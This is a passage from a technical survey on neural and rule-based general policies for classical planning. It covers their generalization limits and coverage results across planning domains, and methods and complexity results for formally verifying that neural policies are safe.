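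Rule-based policies with standard feature grammars share the C2 limit, and both they and neural policies can get around it if facts are added to the state. In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues added combined relations to Logistics, such as the city in which a package is located. Coverage rose from 17 to all 28 instances when revisits were banned, but only from 0 to 4 when they were allowed, so the missing relations cannot have been the only cause of failure.

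### Limits on distance

Each layer carries information across one fact, so the number of layers limits the distances the network can compute. With 30 layers, it can't compute a shortest distance greater than 30. This explains many of the failures in Reward and Spanner, where the nearest reward or the gate may be further away.

The same limit affects the simplest Blocksworld task. In their 2021 paper, Ståhlberg and colleagues give an exact formula for the number of moves still needed to clear a block:

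V = h + Σ (2k − 1) · b(k), with k running from 1 to N.

Here h is 1 if the gripper is holding a block and the goal is not yet true, and b(k) is 1 if exactly k blocks are above the target. Both are 0 otherwise. C2 can express each b(k) by reusing its two variables on the way up the tower, but the sum must stop at some N, which depends on the number of layers. The two-rule policy from the first section has no such limit because a program computes its feature n by following the tower to the top.

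Extra facts also help in Spanner. Ståhlberg and colleagues added a relation between each location and every location further along the path, so that the network can find the distance to the gate by counting. On a smaller set of 36 tests, a ten-layer network solved 12 instances without the new relation. With it, a five-layer network solved 31 and a two-layer network solved all 36. The relation makes the input much longer, adding about 10,000 facts for 100 locations.

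### Optimal policies and general policies

Another cause is that reinforcement learning usually rewards the shortest plans. Finding these is NP-hard in Blocksworld, Logistics and Miconic, so a network of this kind, which does only a fast calculation, probably can't represent an optimal policy for the whole domain. There are simple policies that take a few extra moves, such as putting every block on the table in Blocksworld and then building the towers.

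The 2022 study tested this by changing its training condition. The main version requires V to be at least 1 more than the lowest V among the state's neighbours, while the alternative requires it to be exactly 1 more, which only the true shortest distance satisfies. With the exact condition, coverage fell from 20 of 20 to none in Blocksworld and from 17 of 28 to 1 in Logistics. Total coverage with the ban fell from 243 to 199, although Reward improved slightly.

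This conflict doesn't always cause failure. The actor-critic policies were also trained to minimise the number of moves, yet they solved all 26 test instances of Blocksworld with several towers. Ståhlberg and colleagues call a similar result for single towers unexpected. In Logistics, the conflict did reduce coverage, as they had predicted. Adding a fact about whether a package is in the right city gave 91 per cent coverage. When they also trained the policy to reach the goal without a loop, rather than to find short plans, coverage rose to 100 per cent.

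The actor-critic policies failed on some instances of the original Spanner domain, although C2 can express the features that detect its dead ends. They solved only 18 and 15 of 22 instances, and failed when an instance had more nuts or spanners than the training instances. A variant that calculated exact values for the training states solved all 22, which suggests that the other versions had sampled too few dead ends during training.

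### Vectors for pairs of objects

Adding facts by hand requires someone to work out which relations a domain needs. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) changes the input so that the network can combine relations itself. Its network, R-GNN[t], keeps a vector for each pair of objects instead of one for each object, and adds artificial facts that connect the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). The number t controls how many relations the network can chain together.

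In Logistics, one such fact connects the pairs (package, truck), (truck, city) and (package, city). The vector for the last pair can then reflect both where the package is and whether the city is its destination. Keeping a vector for every triple of objects would have a similar effect, but 50 objects would then need 125,000 vectors instead of 2,500.

With t = 1, coverage in Logistics rose from 10 to 20 of 20 test instances. Using pairs without the connecting facts gave only 9, so the gain came from those facts. In a version of Visitall that describes a grid by its coordinates, coverage rose from 5 to 20 of 20. In Vacuum, where robots with different maps clean a location, the plain network already solved all 20 instances, but it took 4,317 moves in total, while R-GNN[1] took 192. From this difference, which coverage does not measure, Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that the plain network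 had reached its goals by accident.

In Gripper, which does not need the extra expressive power, coverage fell from 18 of 18 to 11 of 18. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to the large number of messages, which slows training, so 12 hours of training may have been too short.

A network may also fail to learn a policy that its architecture can express. Edge Transformers, which are as expressive as three-variable logic, solved none of the 20 Logistics instances.

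### Larger instances and different training runs

A single coverage figure depends on the instance sizes in the test set. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead measures coverage separately for each size, generating instances until the estimate is precise enough. For one Blocksworld policy, coverage declined steadily as the number of blocks grew. The standard test set from the 2023 International Planning Competition did not show this decline, because it has large gaps between sizes and the policy scored either 0 or 100 per cent on most of the sizes it includes.

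The results also depended on which version of the network was kept. A network changes throughout training, and researchers keep the version that does best on a separate validation set. Gros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a version from the same training run. In Logistics, the chosen policies kept their coverage above 30 per cent up to 13, 15 or 29 objects, and in Transport up to 23, 37 or 67. The best method kept generating larger validation instances as long as the policy could solve enough of them. Runs had a limited number of moves, so some that failed may have succeeded with more.

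Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) changed what the network learns in a follow-up with the same main title, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*. Their new networks score the possible actions in the current state, which is four to 18 times faster on average than scoring every neighbouring state. At first these policies did very badly. They had learned only from the actions in a planner's shortest plans, so they often gave the other actions the same score. Müller and colleagues added a penalty for this. On competition test sets from seven domains, the best of the new policies averaged 59.7 per cent coverage, compared with 27.0 per cent for the older kind and 54.9 per cent for LAMA-first, a version of the classical planner LAMA.

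Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, combined a network with a small search. The search explores sequences of actions from the current state and keeps a new state only if it contains something that has not appeared earlier. The network scores all the kept states together, and the policy jumps to the best one. In Delivery, two jumps per package are enough on a grid of any size, one to pick up the package and one to deliver it, so the network no longer has to measure the distances in between.

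The table shows how many of the 90 competition instances in each domain this policy solved. For comparison, it includes LAMA and a policy from the same study that chooses one action at a time.

| Domain | Network with search | Network alone | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 76 | 57 |
| Miconic | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 88 | 51 | 90 |
| Transport | 86 | 74 | 72 |
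| Ferry | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Rovers | 67 | 27 | 78 |
| Childsnack | 64 | 41 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total of 900 | 668 | 519 | 586 |

The Blocksworld policy was trained on instances with at most 20 blocks and solved every test instance, the largest of which had 488 blocks. On a separate test set, the combined method also solved every Logistics instance. But size still limits generalisation in other domains. In Childsnack, the policy solved all 60 easy and medium instances but only 4 of the 30 hard ones, some of which have tens of millions of possible actions in a single state.

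These figures come from networks selected for good performance. Müller and colleagues trained three networks per domain and used the one with the best validation score. Aichmüller and colleagues trained five, tested the five best versions and reported the best result, so their figures show what the method can achieve rather than what a typical training run gives. Both teams also prevented their policies from revisiting states.

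### Do neural policies generalise less well?

The simpler domains give the fairest comparison because the 2022 neural study used the same ones as Francès and colleagues' rule learner, except that it added Logistics and changed Spanner. The rule learner found policies for all its domains, and a handwritten argument for Reward covers grids of every size. The neural policy solved 11 of 15 Reward instances, but 3 when it was allowed to revisit states. Neural policies do generalise less well here, and the limit on distance explains much of the gap.

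The evidence is mixed on harder domains. Bonet and Geffner's rule learner found no policy for Logistics, whereas several neural methods now solve every test instance. In Childsnack, the rule learner's policy solved 41.7 per cent of larger instances, and the 2026 network with search solved 71 per cent. Rules do better in Floortile. The rule-based policy that a language model wrote solved all 100 of its tests, while Müller and colleagues' best network solved 37.8 per cent of the competition instances and Aichmüller and colleagues' solved none. These comparisons are rough because the test sets differ, and few studies run both kinds of policy on the same instances.

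Rule-based and neural methods also tend to fail differently. Bonet and Geffner's rule learner can report that a feature is missing, whereas neural training always returns a policy and only testing shows where it fails. Rules can also contain hidden faults, as those for Driverlog did.

### Losing to unusual play in Go

Average coverage gives little information about the worst case, which a proof would have to account for. For example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The trained program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the trained program. Its best-known method is to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger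 until it is too late. One of the researchers learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

The weakness was hard to remove even once it was known. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions of this kind, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs, mostly with variations on the same ring.

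## Verifying a neural policy on a problem of fixed size

The weights of a large trained network determine exactly what it computes, and a program can reason about that calculation even though nobody can read a strategy off the weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses two small networks to show the difference between understanding a network and checking it. Each has two inputs and three ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The first network has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and a short calculation shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is harder to see what it computes. For inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, so it also seems to return roughly the larger input.

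The network's largest error can be found without interpreting the weights. For inputs between 0 and 10 there are three cases, depending on which units output zero, and in each case the output is a linear formula. Comparing these formulas with the larger input shows that the network is never wrong by more than about 0.85. The error is largest for the inputs 10 and 0, where the network returns about 10.85. The two sampled outputs did not reveal an error this large, since both were off by less than 0.05.

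Verification tools do this kind of calculation for larger networks, including neural policies. In this work, a policy is "safe" if it never reaches a state marked as a failure, whereas in generalized planning it is "safe" if it never reaches a dead end. Each proof below covers one problem with a fixed list of state variables. Proofs that cover every problem size need further methods.

### Checking a single decision

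The simplest check concerns one decision. Someone specifies a region of inputs and a set of actions that are unsafe there, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region makes the network choose an unsafe action. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every sensor reading within a margin of error, and the unsafe action is driving forward.

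A smaller version fits on paper. Let x be the distance to the obstacle in metres, and suppose the network computes

y = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2).

The robot drives forward if y is greater than 2 and stops otherwise. We want to prove that it always stops when the obstacle is at most 4 metres away.

One method is to split the problem into cases. Each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula.

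| First unit | Second unit | Distances | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | x − 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 2 to 4 | 3 − x | 1 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last case is impossible because x can't be below 1 and above 2 at once. In the other cases y is at most 1, so the robot always stops. If the robot drove forward whenever y was greater than 0.5, the second case would give a counterexample, because y is 1 at a distance of 2 metres.

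A second method calculates a range for each unit. For distances from 0 to 4, the first unit outputs between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. So y lies between −4 and 3, which doesn't rule out a value above 2. This range is too wide because it combines the first unit's output at 4 metres with the second unit's output at 2 metres or less, and no single distance produces both. Splitting the region solves the problem:

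- From 0 to 2 metres, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1.
- From 2 to 3 metres, the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 2.
- From 3 to 4 metres, the first unit outputs at most 3 and the second at least 1, so y is at most 1.

Ranges calculated in this way may be too wide but are never too narrow, so a proof based on them is valid. A property that can't be proved from them may still be true.

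### Why the cases multiply

Two units gave four cases, and each further unit can double the number. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 units each has up to 2^128 cases, or about 3 × 10^38. Many of them are usually impossible, but a verifier can't always tell which without a long search.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and repairs gaps in a proof from 2017. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time for every network. The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of ReLU units being on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest is a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the question can be answered in polynomial time.

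To show that the question is hard, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds up one such expression for each condition, and further units make it possible to require that every input be exactly 0 or 1. With ten conditions, the output can reach 10 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all these puzzles, which are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

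The problem stays hard when the network is simplified in other ways. Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input and four units in each layer. Even approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

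These are worst-case results, so they don't show whether a particular trained policy is hard to verify or how large a network a tool can handle in practice.

### What current tools can do

Leading verifiers combine the two methods from the robot example. They calculate ranges, split the cases that remain undecided and repeat. For distances from 0 to 2 metres, for instance, the range for the second unit shows that it is off, so the verifier does not need to split on it. Leading verifiers also calculate tighter bounds than simple ranges by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs.

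*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which runs its bound calculations on graphics processors, came first. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

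The competition has also had to deal with rounding, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers run the network with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs, and a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if its outputs also meet the specification exactly. A result may still depend on rounding when an output is very close to the limit. The proofs about rule-based policies in earlier sections avoid this problem because their features are whole numbers or true-or-false values.

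Marzari and colleagues report that methods based on bounds outperform exact solvers as the number of properties to check grows. The difference is greater for the harder task of finding every input that leads to an unsafe action. On VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. Three approximate methods took 12.8, 0.65 and 0.3 seconds, and each found between 90 and 91 per cent of the unsafe region. The two fastest had errors of 0.02 and 0.06 per cent. These approximate maps of the unsafe region can show engineers where a policy needs more training, but they can't prove that the remaining inputs are safe, because they miss nearly a tenth of the region.

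### Checking a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree makes the one-step check much easier. Suppose a robot's policy is the following tree:

- If the obstacle is at most 3 metres away, stop.
- If it is further away and the speed is at most 1, drive forward.
- If it is further away and the speed is above 1, stop.

Each line is a leaf of the tree. To check whether the robot always stops within 4 metres, we compare the region within 4 metres with each leaf. The region overlaps the second leaf between 3 and 4 metres, where the robot may drive forward, so the property is false. The check needs one comparison per leaf, and the tree already lists its leaves. In a ReLU network, the cases are implicit, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

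This advantage shrinks when the check covers many steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify tree policies by following sets of states through time. They start with a box that contains all the starting states, cut it along the boundaries of the leaves, and calculate where each piece can go under its leaf's action. They then repeat this with the resulting boxes. A tree with L leaves can split each box into L pieces at every step, so the number of boxes can grow quickly even though the program discards duplicates and boxes that lie inside others.

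On CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, this method initially verified an average of 63.8 steps out of 200. König and colleagues then retrained the policies on the states that had led to violations, which raised the average to at least 92.7. But no policy with a near-maximal reward passed the check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these policies may still be safe, because the boxes can include states that the policy never reaches, and some checks ran out of memory. The method did better on a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a policy proven to get the car to the top within 200 steps from every standard starting position.

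### From one decision to a whole run

A one-step check can miss failures that develop over time. In Spanner, for instance, walking past a needed spanner causes no immediate harm, so the check could forbid that move only if someone had already identified the states in which it is a mistake. The check can also reject a safe policy, because the region it checks may contain states that the policy never reaches.

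One solution is to join several copies of the network, so that each copy receives the state produced by the previous copy's action. A solver can then search for a run that fails within, say, ten steps. This requires ten copies, and the number of cases multiplies with each one. The search also doesn't cover failures after the tenth step.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, avoid this by reasoning about groups of states. Their method, policy predicate abstraction, puts two states in the same group if the same predicates (true-or-false conditions) are true in both. It then determines which groups the policy can move between.

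Suppose a rover has x units of fuel and needs y units to return to base, where both are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Drilling uses one unit of fuel, and resting changes nothing. The rover fails if x is less than y. At the start it has enough fuel to return, and y is at most 2. A neural policy decides when to drill. Suppose it drills exactly when x is at least 3, although nobody has worked this out from its weights. With the help of later refinements, the method proceeds as follows:

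1. **Group the states.** With the single predicate x ≥ y, there are two groups, one with 21 states where the rover has enough fuel and one with 15 failure states.
2. **Find the possible moves between groups.** A solver checks whether the first group contains a state in which the network chooses to drill and the result is a failure. It does, because the network drills when x and y are both 3, which leaves two units of fuel.
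3. **Search for a path to failure.** If there were none, the policy would be safe. Here, one drilling move leads from the group that contains the starting states to the failure group.
4. **Look for a real run along this path.** The rover may start with x and y both equal to 2, and drilling would then cause a failure. But the network chooses to rest in that state, so this run doesn't happen.
5. **Refine the groups.** The method adds predicates that separate the state where the network rests from the one where it drills. Here these are x < 3 and y < 3. It then returns to step 2.

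With the new predicates, every starting state is in a group with y < 3. If x is at least 3, the network may drill, but at least two units of fuel remain, enough to return. If x is below 3, the network doesn't drill. No path leads to failure any more, so the policy is safe from all 15 starting states for runs of any length.

The proof is valid because the groups preserve every move the policy can make. They may add moves it can't make, as the first attempt did, but these can only cause false alarms. Each question in step 2 is about a single decision and needs only one copy of the network. To answer it faster, Vinzent and colleagues first let the variables take fractional values so that they can use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If there is no fractional solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If the solver finds x = 2.5, the program can split the question into x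 ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and try again.

### How far policy predicate abstraction gets

In the 2022 version, people had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A path can be a false alarm either because the network chooses a different action, as in the rover example, or because no real sequence of states follows the path under any policy. Their program adds different predicates in each case. They prove that the program always ends with a correct answer, because there are finitely many states and every refinement separates some that were previously grouped together.

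The proof doesn't limit how long this takes. Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 neural policies for versions of Blocksworld, sliding-tile puzzles and package delivery, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Within 12 hours per policy, the best version of their program proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. A general-purpose verification tool, nuXmv, also found failures in the 6 unsafe policies, sometimes much faster, but proved none safe.

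The size of the network can greatly affect the running time. For one version of Blocksworld with four blocks, the check took about 6 minutes with 16 units per layer, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. By comparison, a person can prove by hand that the two rules for clearing a block are correct, and the proof covers any number of blocks.

The property the program proves is also weaker than correctness, which requires a policy to be closed and acyclic as well. Under the 2022 definition, a run ends if the network selects an action that isn't possible in the current state, so a policy that gets stuck can count as safe.

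These proofs consider every possible outcome of an action, however unlikely, so one rare slip of the gripper is enough for a policy to count as unsafe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the method to probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026). For policies that choose their actions at random, Bacci and Parker calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

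If a policy can reach only a moderate number of states, a program can check it without analyzing the network itself. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) run the network on each reachable state and build a complete model of what can happen. The time this takes depends mainly on the number of states and hardly on the size of the network. For the wall-climbing game Crazy Climber, the program took 22 minutes to build a model with 40,960 states.

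The Crazy Climber result also shows that a safety proof for one way of choosing actions from a network's output may not apply to another. The probability of a collision was 0 when the program always took the network's most probable action, but 1 when it drew actions at random from the network's probabilities, because even an unlikely mistake eventually happens.

### Policies made of logical formulas

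If rules are easier to verify than ordinary networks, a network built from logical formulas might combine some advantages of both. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested this idea in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026) by checking both kinds of policy on the same problems.

A formula neural network turns the state into true-or-false inputs, such as "x = 3" or "y ≤ 5". Each unit in its hidden layer combines some of these into a formula, using either "and" or "or". The output layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the true formulas, and the policy takes the possible action with the highest score. People can read the formulas, but the choice of action still depends on a weighted sum, unlike in the rule-based policies of earlier sections.

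Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 benchmarks, including Blocksworld with four or six blocks, package transport, an aircraft logistics problem and a truck that may slip on an icy road. Most of the benchmarks had more than 100 million possible states, and the largest had at least 10^45. Depending on the training method, the formula network learned either to choose the same action as the neural policy or to reproduce the policy's scores for all actions.

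Putrich and colleagues also compared two kinds of input. The simpler kind has one true-or-false input for every value of every variable. The other uses conditions taken from the problem description, such as those that determine when an action is possible. They then checked each policy using policy predicate abstraction, with a limit of 24 hours. The table shows the outcomes and the average percentage of simulated runs that reached the goal or a failure state.

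| Policy | Inputs | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unfinished | Goal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
| Formula, learned from actions | values | 0 | 7 | 19 | 81% | 6% |
| Formula, learned from actions | conditions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Formula, learned from scores | values | 2 | 3 | 21 | 52% | 18% |
| Formula, learned from scores | conditions | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

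The check finished for 5 of the 26 neural policies. It finished for 12 formula policies that had learned from actions and 16 that had learned from scores. Checking a formula policy was often at least ten times faster than checking the neural policy on the same benchmark. In the two most extreme cases, the time fell from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds, and both formula policies were safe. For Transport, the program proved a formula policy safe although the neural policy it had learned from was unsafe.

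However, most of the additional results showed that the policy was unsafe. Of the finished checks, 11 of 12 and 12 of 16 found the formula policy unsafe. The largest number of safety proofs for any kind of formula policy was 4, the same as for the neural policies. Formula networks thus made it easier to reach a verdict, but they added few, if any, benchmarks with a policy known to be safe.

The choice of inputs explains much of the improvement. With one input per value, checks finished for only 7 and 5 formula policies, compared with 5 neural ones. Using conditions from the problem description as inputs shortened the average formula from 47 to 6 terms for policies learned from actions, and from 65 to 8 for those learned from scores. A policy written in logic can evidently still be hard to verify if its formulas are long.

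The comparison also favours formula policies because Putrich and colleagues trained them with several settings for each benchmark and reported the policy with the best verification result, while there was only one neural policy per benchmark. They preferred a proof of safety to a failure, and a failure to an unfinished check. They argue that choosing the best settings for each problem is realistic because people would use the policy for a long time. When they chose one formula policy per benchmark from both training methods, putting safety first and reaching the goal second, 11 checks finished, again with 4 proofs of safety. These policies reached the goal in 82 per cent of runs, almost as often as the neural ones.

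Putrich and colleagues also used different solvers: Marabou for the neural policies and the general-purpose solver Z3 for the formula policies. The times therefore depend on both the policy and the solver, and a better solver for either kind of policy could change the ratio.

The 21 unfinished checks also make the neural policies look harder to assess than they were. Putrich and colleagues simulated runs of these 21 policies and found failures in 18. The verifier had found one other policy unsafe, so at most 7 of the 26 neural policies could be safe, and the verifier proved that 4 of them are. Simulation can't replace the verifier, but it often finds failures faster.

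A policy can count as safe here without reaching the goal, and the formula policies that learned from scores reached it much less often than the neural ones did. The comparison might be different for a full proof of correctness.

Even so, if "correct" means avoiding failure in a problem of fixed size, the four neural policies are a counterexample to the broadest form of Hofmann and Geffner's claim that neural policies can't be shown to be correct. But the claim is about general policies, and the proofs here don't cover larger problems.

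### Memory, transformers and graph networks

Most of the methods above assume that a policy's action depends only on the current state. This assumption fails for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues explain that verifying such a network requires determining which memories can arise from real histories. Computing the exact set is usually infeasible, but a verifier that includes memories outside it may report failures that could never happen.

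Transformers are also difficult to verify because attention, which calculates how much weight to give each part of the input, doesn't divide into linear cases as a ReLU network does. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for transformers, but Marzari and colleagues say that existing methods don't work well for large transformers or histories of varying length. Verification over many steps matters most for policies, but it has no standard benchmarks, so progress is hard to measure.

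Both limits affect the neural general policies from the previous section. Many of them relied on a ban on revisiting states, which is a form of memory, so a proof about the network alone would not describe how the policy behaves. They also use graph neural networks, whereas the programs for policy predicate abstraction accept only networks with a fixed list of inputs. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues named support for graph neural networks as a major remaining step.

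## Guarantees for neural policies over unlimited sizes and times

The proofs about neural policies so far each cover one problem with a fixed list of variables, whereas a short argument shows that the two rules for clearing a block work for any number of blocks. A comparable proof for a neural policy has to cover instances of every size and runs of every length. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately. Logicians ask what a GNN can output on graphs of any size, and control engineers prove that a neural controller keeps a machine stable or safe forever.

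### One output on every graph

Suppose a graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph whose nodes are blocks and whose edges show which block is on which. It gives each block a score between 0 and 1, and the gripper picks up a block whose score is at least 1/2. We want to prove that the network never selects a block with another block on it.

Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, study questions of this kind as a satisfiability problem. A network accepts a node if its output there is at least 1/2, and it is satisfiable if it accepts some node of some finite graph, however large. The question about blocks takes this form once we add two units to the network. One outputs h, which is 1 if something is on the block and 0 otherwise. The other combines h with the original score a:

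T(a + h − 1),

where T replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If h is 1 the result is a, and if h is 0 the result is 0. The extended network is therefore satisfiable exactly when the original one selects a covered block in some graph. If it is not satisfiable, the original network is safe in this respect for any number of blocks.

Some of the graphs don't represent possible states, such as one with three blocks stacked in a circle. As with the earlier methods that consider too many states, this can cause false alarms but doesn't invalidate a proof.

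A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly. Whether GNN satisfiability is decidable depends on the network's arithmetic and on how much of the graph each layer reads.

### Networks with finitely many values

The function T is called a truncated ReLU. In a local network, each layer reads only a node and its neighbours. If a unit in such a network adds 1/3 for each neighbour and then applies T, it outputs 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it outputs 1 whenever there are three or more neighbours. The next layer multiplies these values by its weights and adds them up. If the weights are fractions, every sum is a multiple of some fixed fraction, and only finitely many multiples lie between 0 and 1.

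Benedikt and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers, so a truncated network has a finite set of possible values even though its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The weights must be rational numbers. With a weight of √2, a unit could compute √2 · s − t for any whole numbers s and t, which gives infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

The output of a local network with L layers at a node depends only on the part of the graph within L steps of that node. If the network accepts a node in some graph, it also accepts the root of a tree that is at most L steps deep and has a limited number of branches at each node. The limit on branches is exponential in the size of the network, but a computer can search for the tree one branch at a time, without storing all of it.

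Satisfiability for local truncated networks is therefore PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the network, although the time may grow exponentially, and it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the number of layers is fixed, the problem is NP-complete, like the one-step check for ordinary ReLU networks.

### Where no algorithm can exist

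An ordinary ReLU's output has no upper limit, so it can pass exact counts from node to node. Suppose a depot has two trucks, one carrying red packages and one carrying blue, and a network has to detect whether they carry the same number. With ReLU units, each truck can pass its package count to the depot, which compares the two counts. Benedikt and colleagues prove that no local truncated network can do this for all loads, because a truck's value stops changing once its load is large enough.

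The ability to pass on exact counts makes satisfiability undecidable for local ReLU networks. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, that of deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do for every equation. Any such equation can be rewritten as a set of simpler equations of the forms x = 1, x = y + z and x = y · z. For each such set, Benedikt and colleagues construct a network that is satisfiable exactly when the equations have a common solution. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve Hilbert's problem.

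Multiplication, the difficult step, is easiest to follow in a network that can also sum values over the whole graph, an operation called global readout. To represent 2 · 3 = 6, take two red nodes, three blue nodes and six green nodes. The network checks that every red node has as many green neighbours as there are blue nodes in the whole graph, and that every green node has exactly one red neighbour. In any graph that passes, the number of green nodes equals the number of red nodes times the number of blue nodes. Truncated units are enough for this check, so with global readout the problem is undecidable even for truncated networks.

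The check compares a count over neighbours with a count over the whole graph. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that satisfiability for truncated networks becomes decidable again if no layer uses both kinds of count. Many GNNs meet this condition because they read the whole graph only in the last layer. The planning networks of Ståhlberg and colleagues also have this structure, but the theorem doesn't cover them directly. It assumes truncated units that add up messages, while those networks keep roughly the largest message.

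### Fixed numbers of bits

These undecidability proofs assume exact arithmetic with numbers of any length. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which again leaves finitely many values, whatever units the network has. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that verification is then PSPACE-complete for local networks, including those with ordinary ReLU units. In one example, the property to prove is that a neural network that looks for bots flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the rest of the social network looks like.

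Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) add global readout in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*. Satisfiability is then NEXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs more than polynomial time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. The problem is NP-complete if the search is limited to counterexamples up to a given number of nodes, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out larger counterexamples.

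The table summarises these results. The results for a fixed number of bits are about directed graphs in which messages travel one way along each edge.

| Arithmetic | Each layer reads neighbours only | Layers can also read the whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable, but decidable if no layer uses both kinds of count |
| Exact fractions, ReLU | Undecidable | Undecidable |
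| Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

Verifying local ReLU networks with exact arithmetic becomes NEXPTIME-complete if messages travel only one way. This exception doesn't apply to planning networks, because they send a message to every object in a fact.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that storing numbers in 8 bits hardly changed the accuracy of the GNNs they tested, but those networks classified nodes rather than choosing actions. Using fewer bits could matter more in planning, because a network that can't store numbers above 127 can't distinguish a tower of 127 blocks from one of 1,000 by counting the blocks.

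### Limits on the number of neighbours

In some domains, the problem limits how much a network can count. For example, a block touches at most one block above it and one below. If every node has a limited number of neighbours and only yes-or-no properties, a local network can encounter only finitely many different neighbourhoods. A program can in principle try them all, even if the network has ReLU units.

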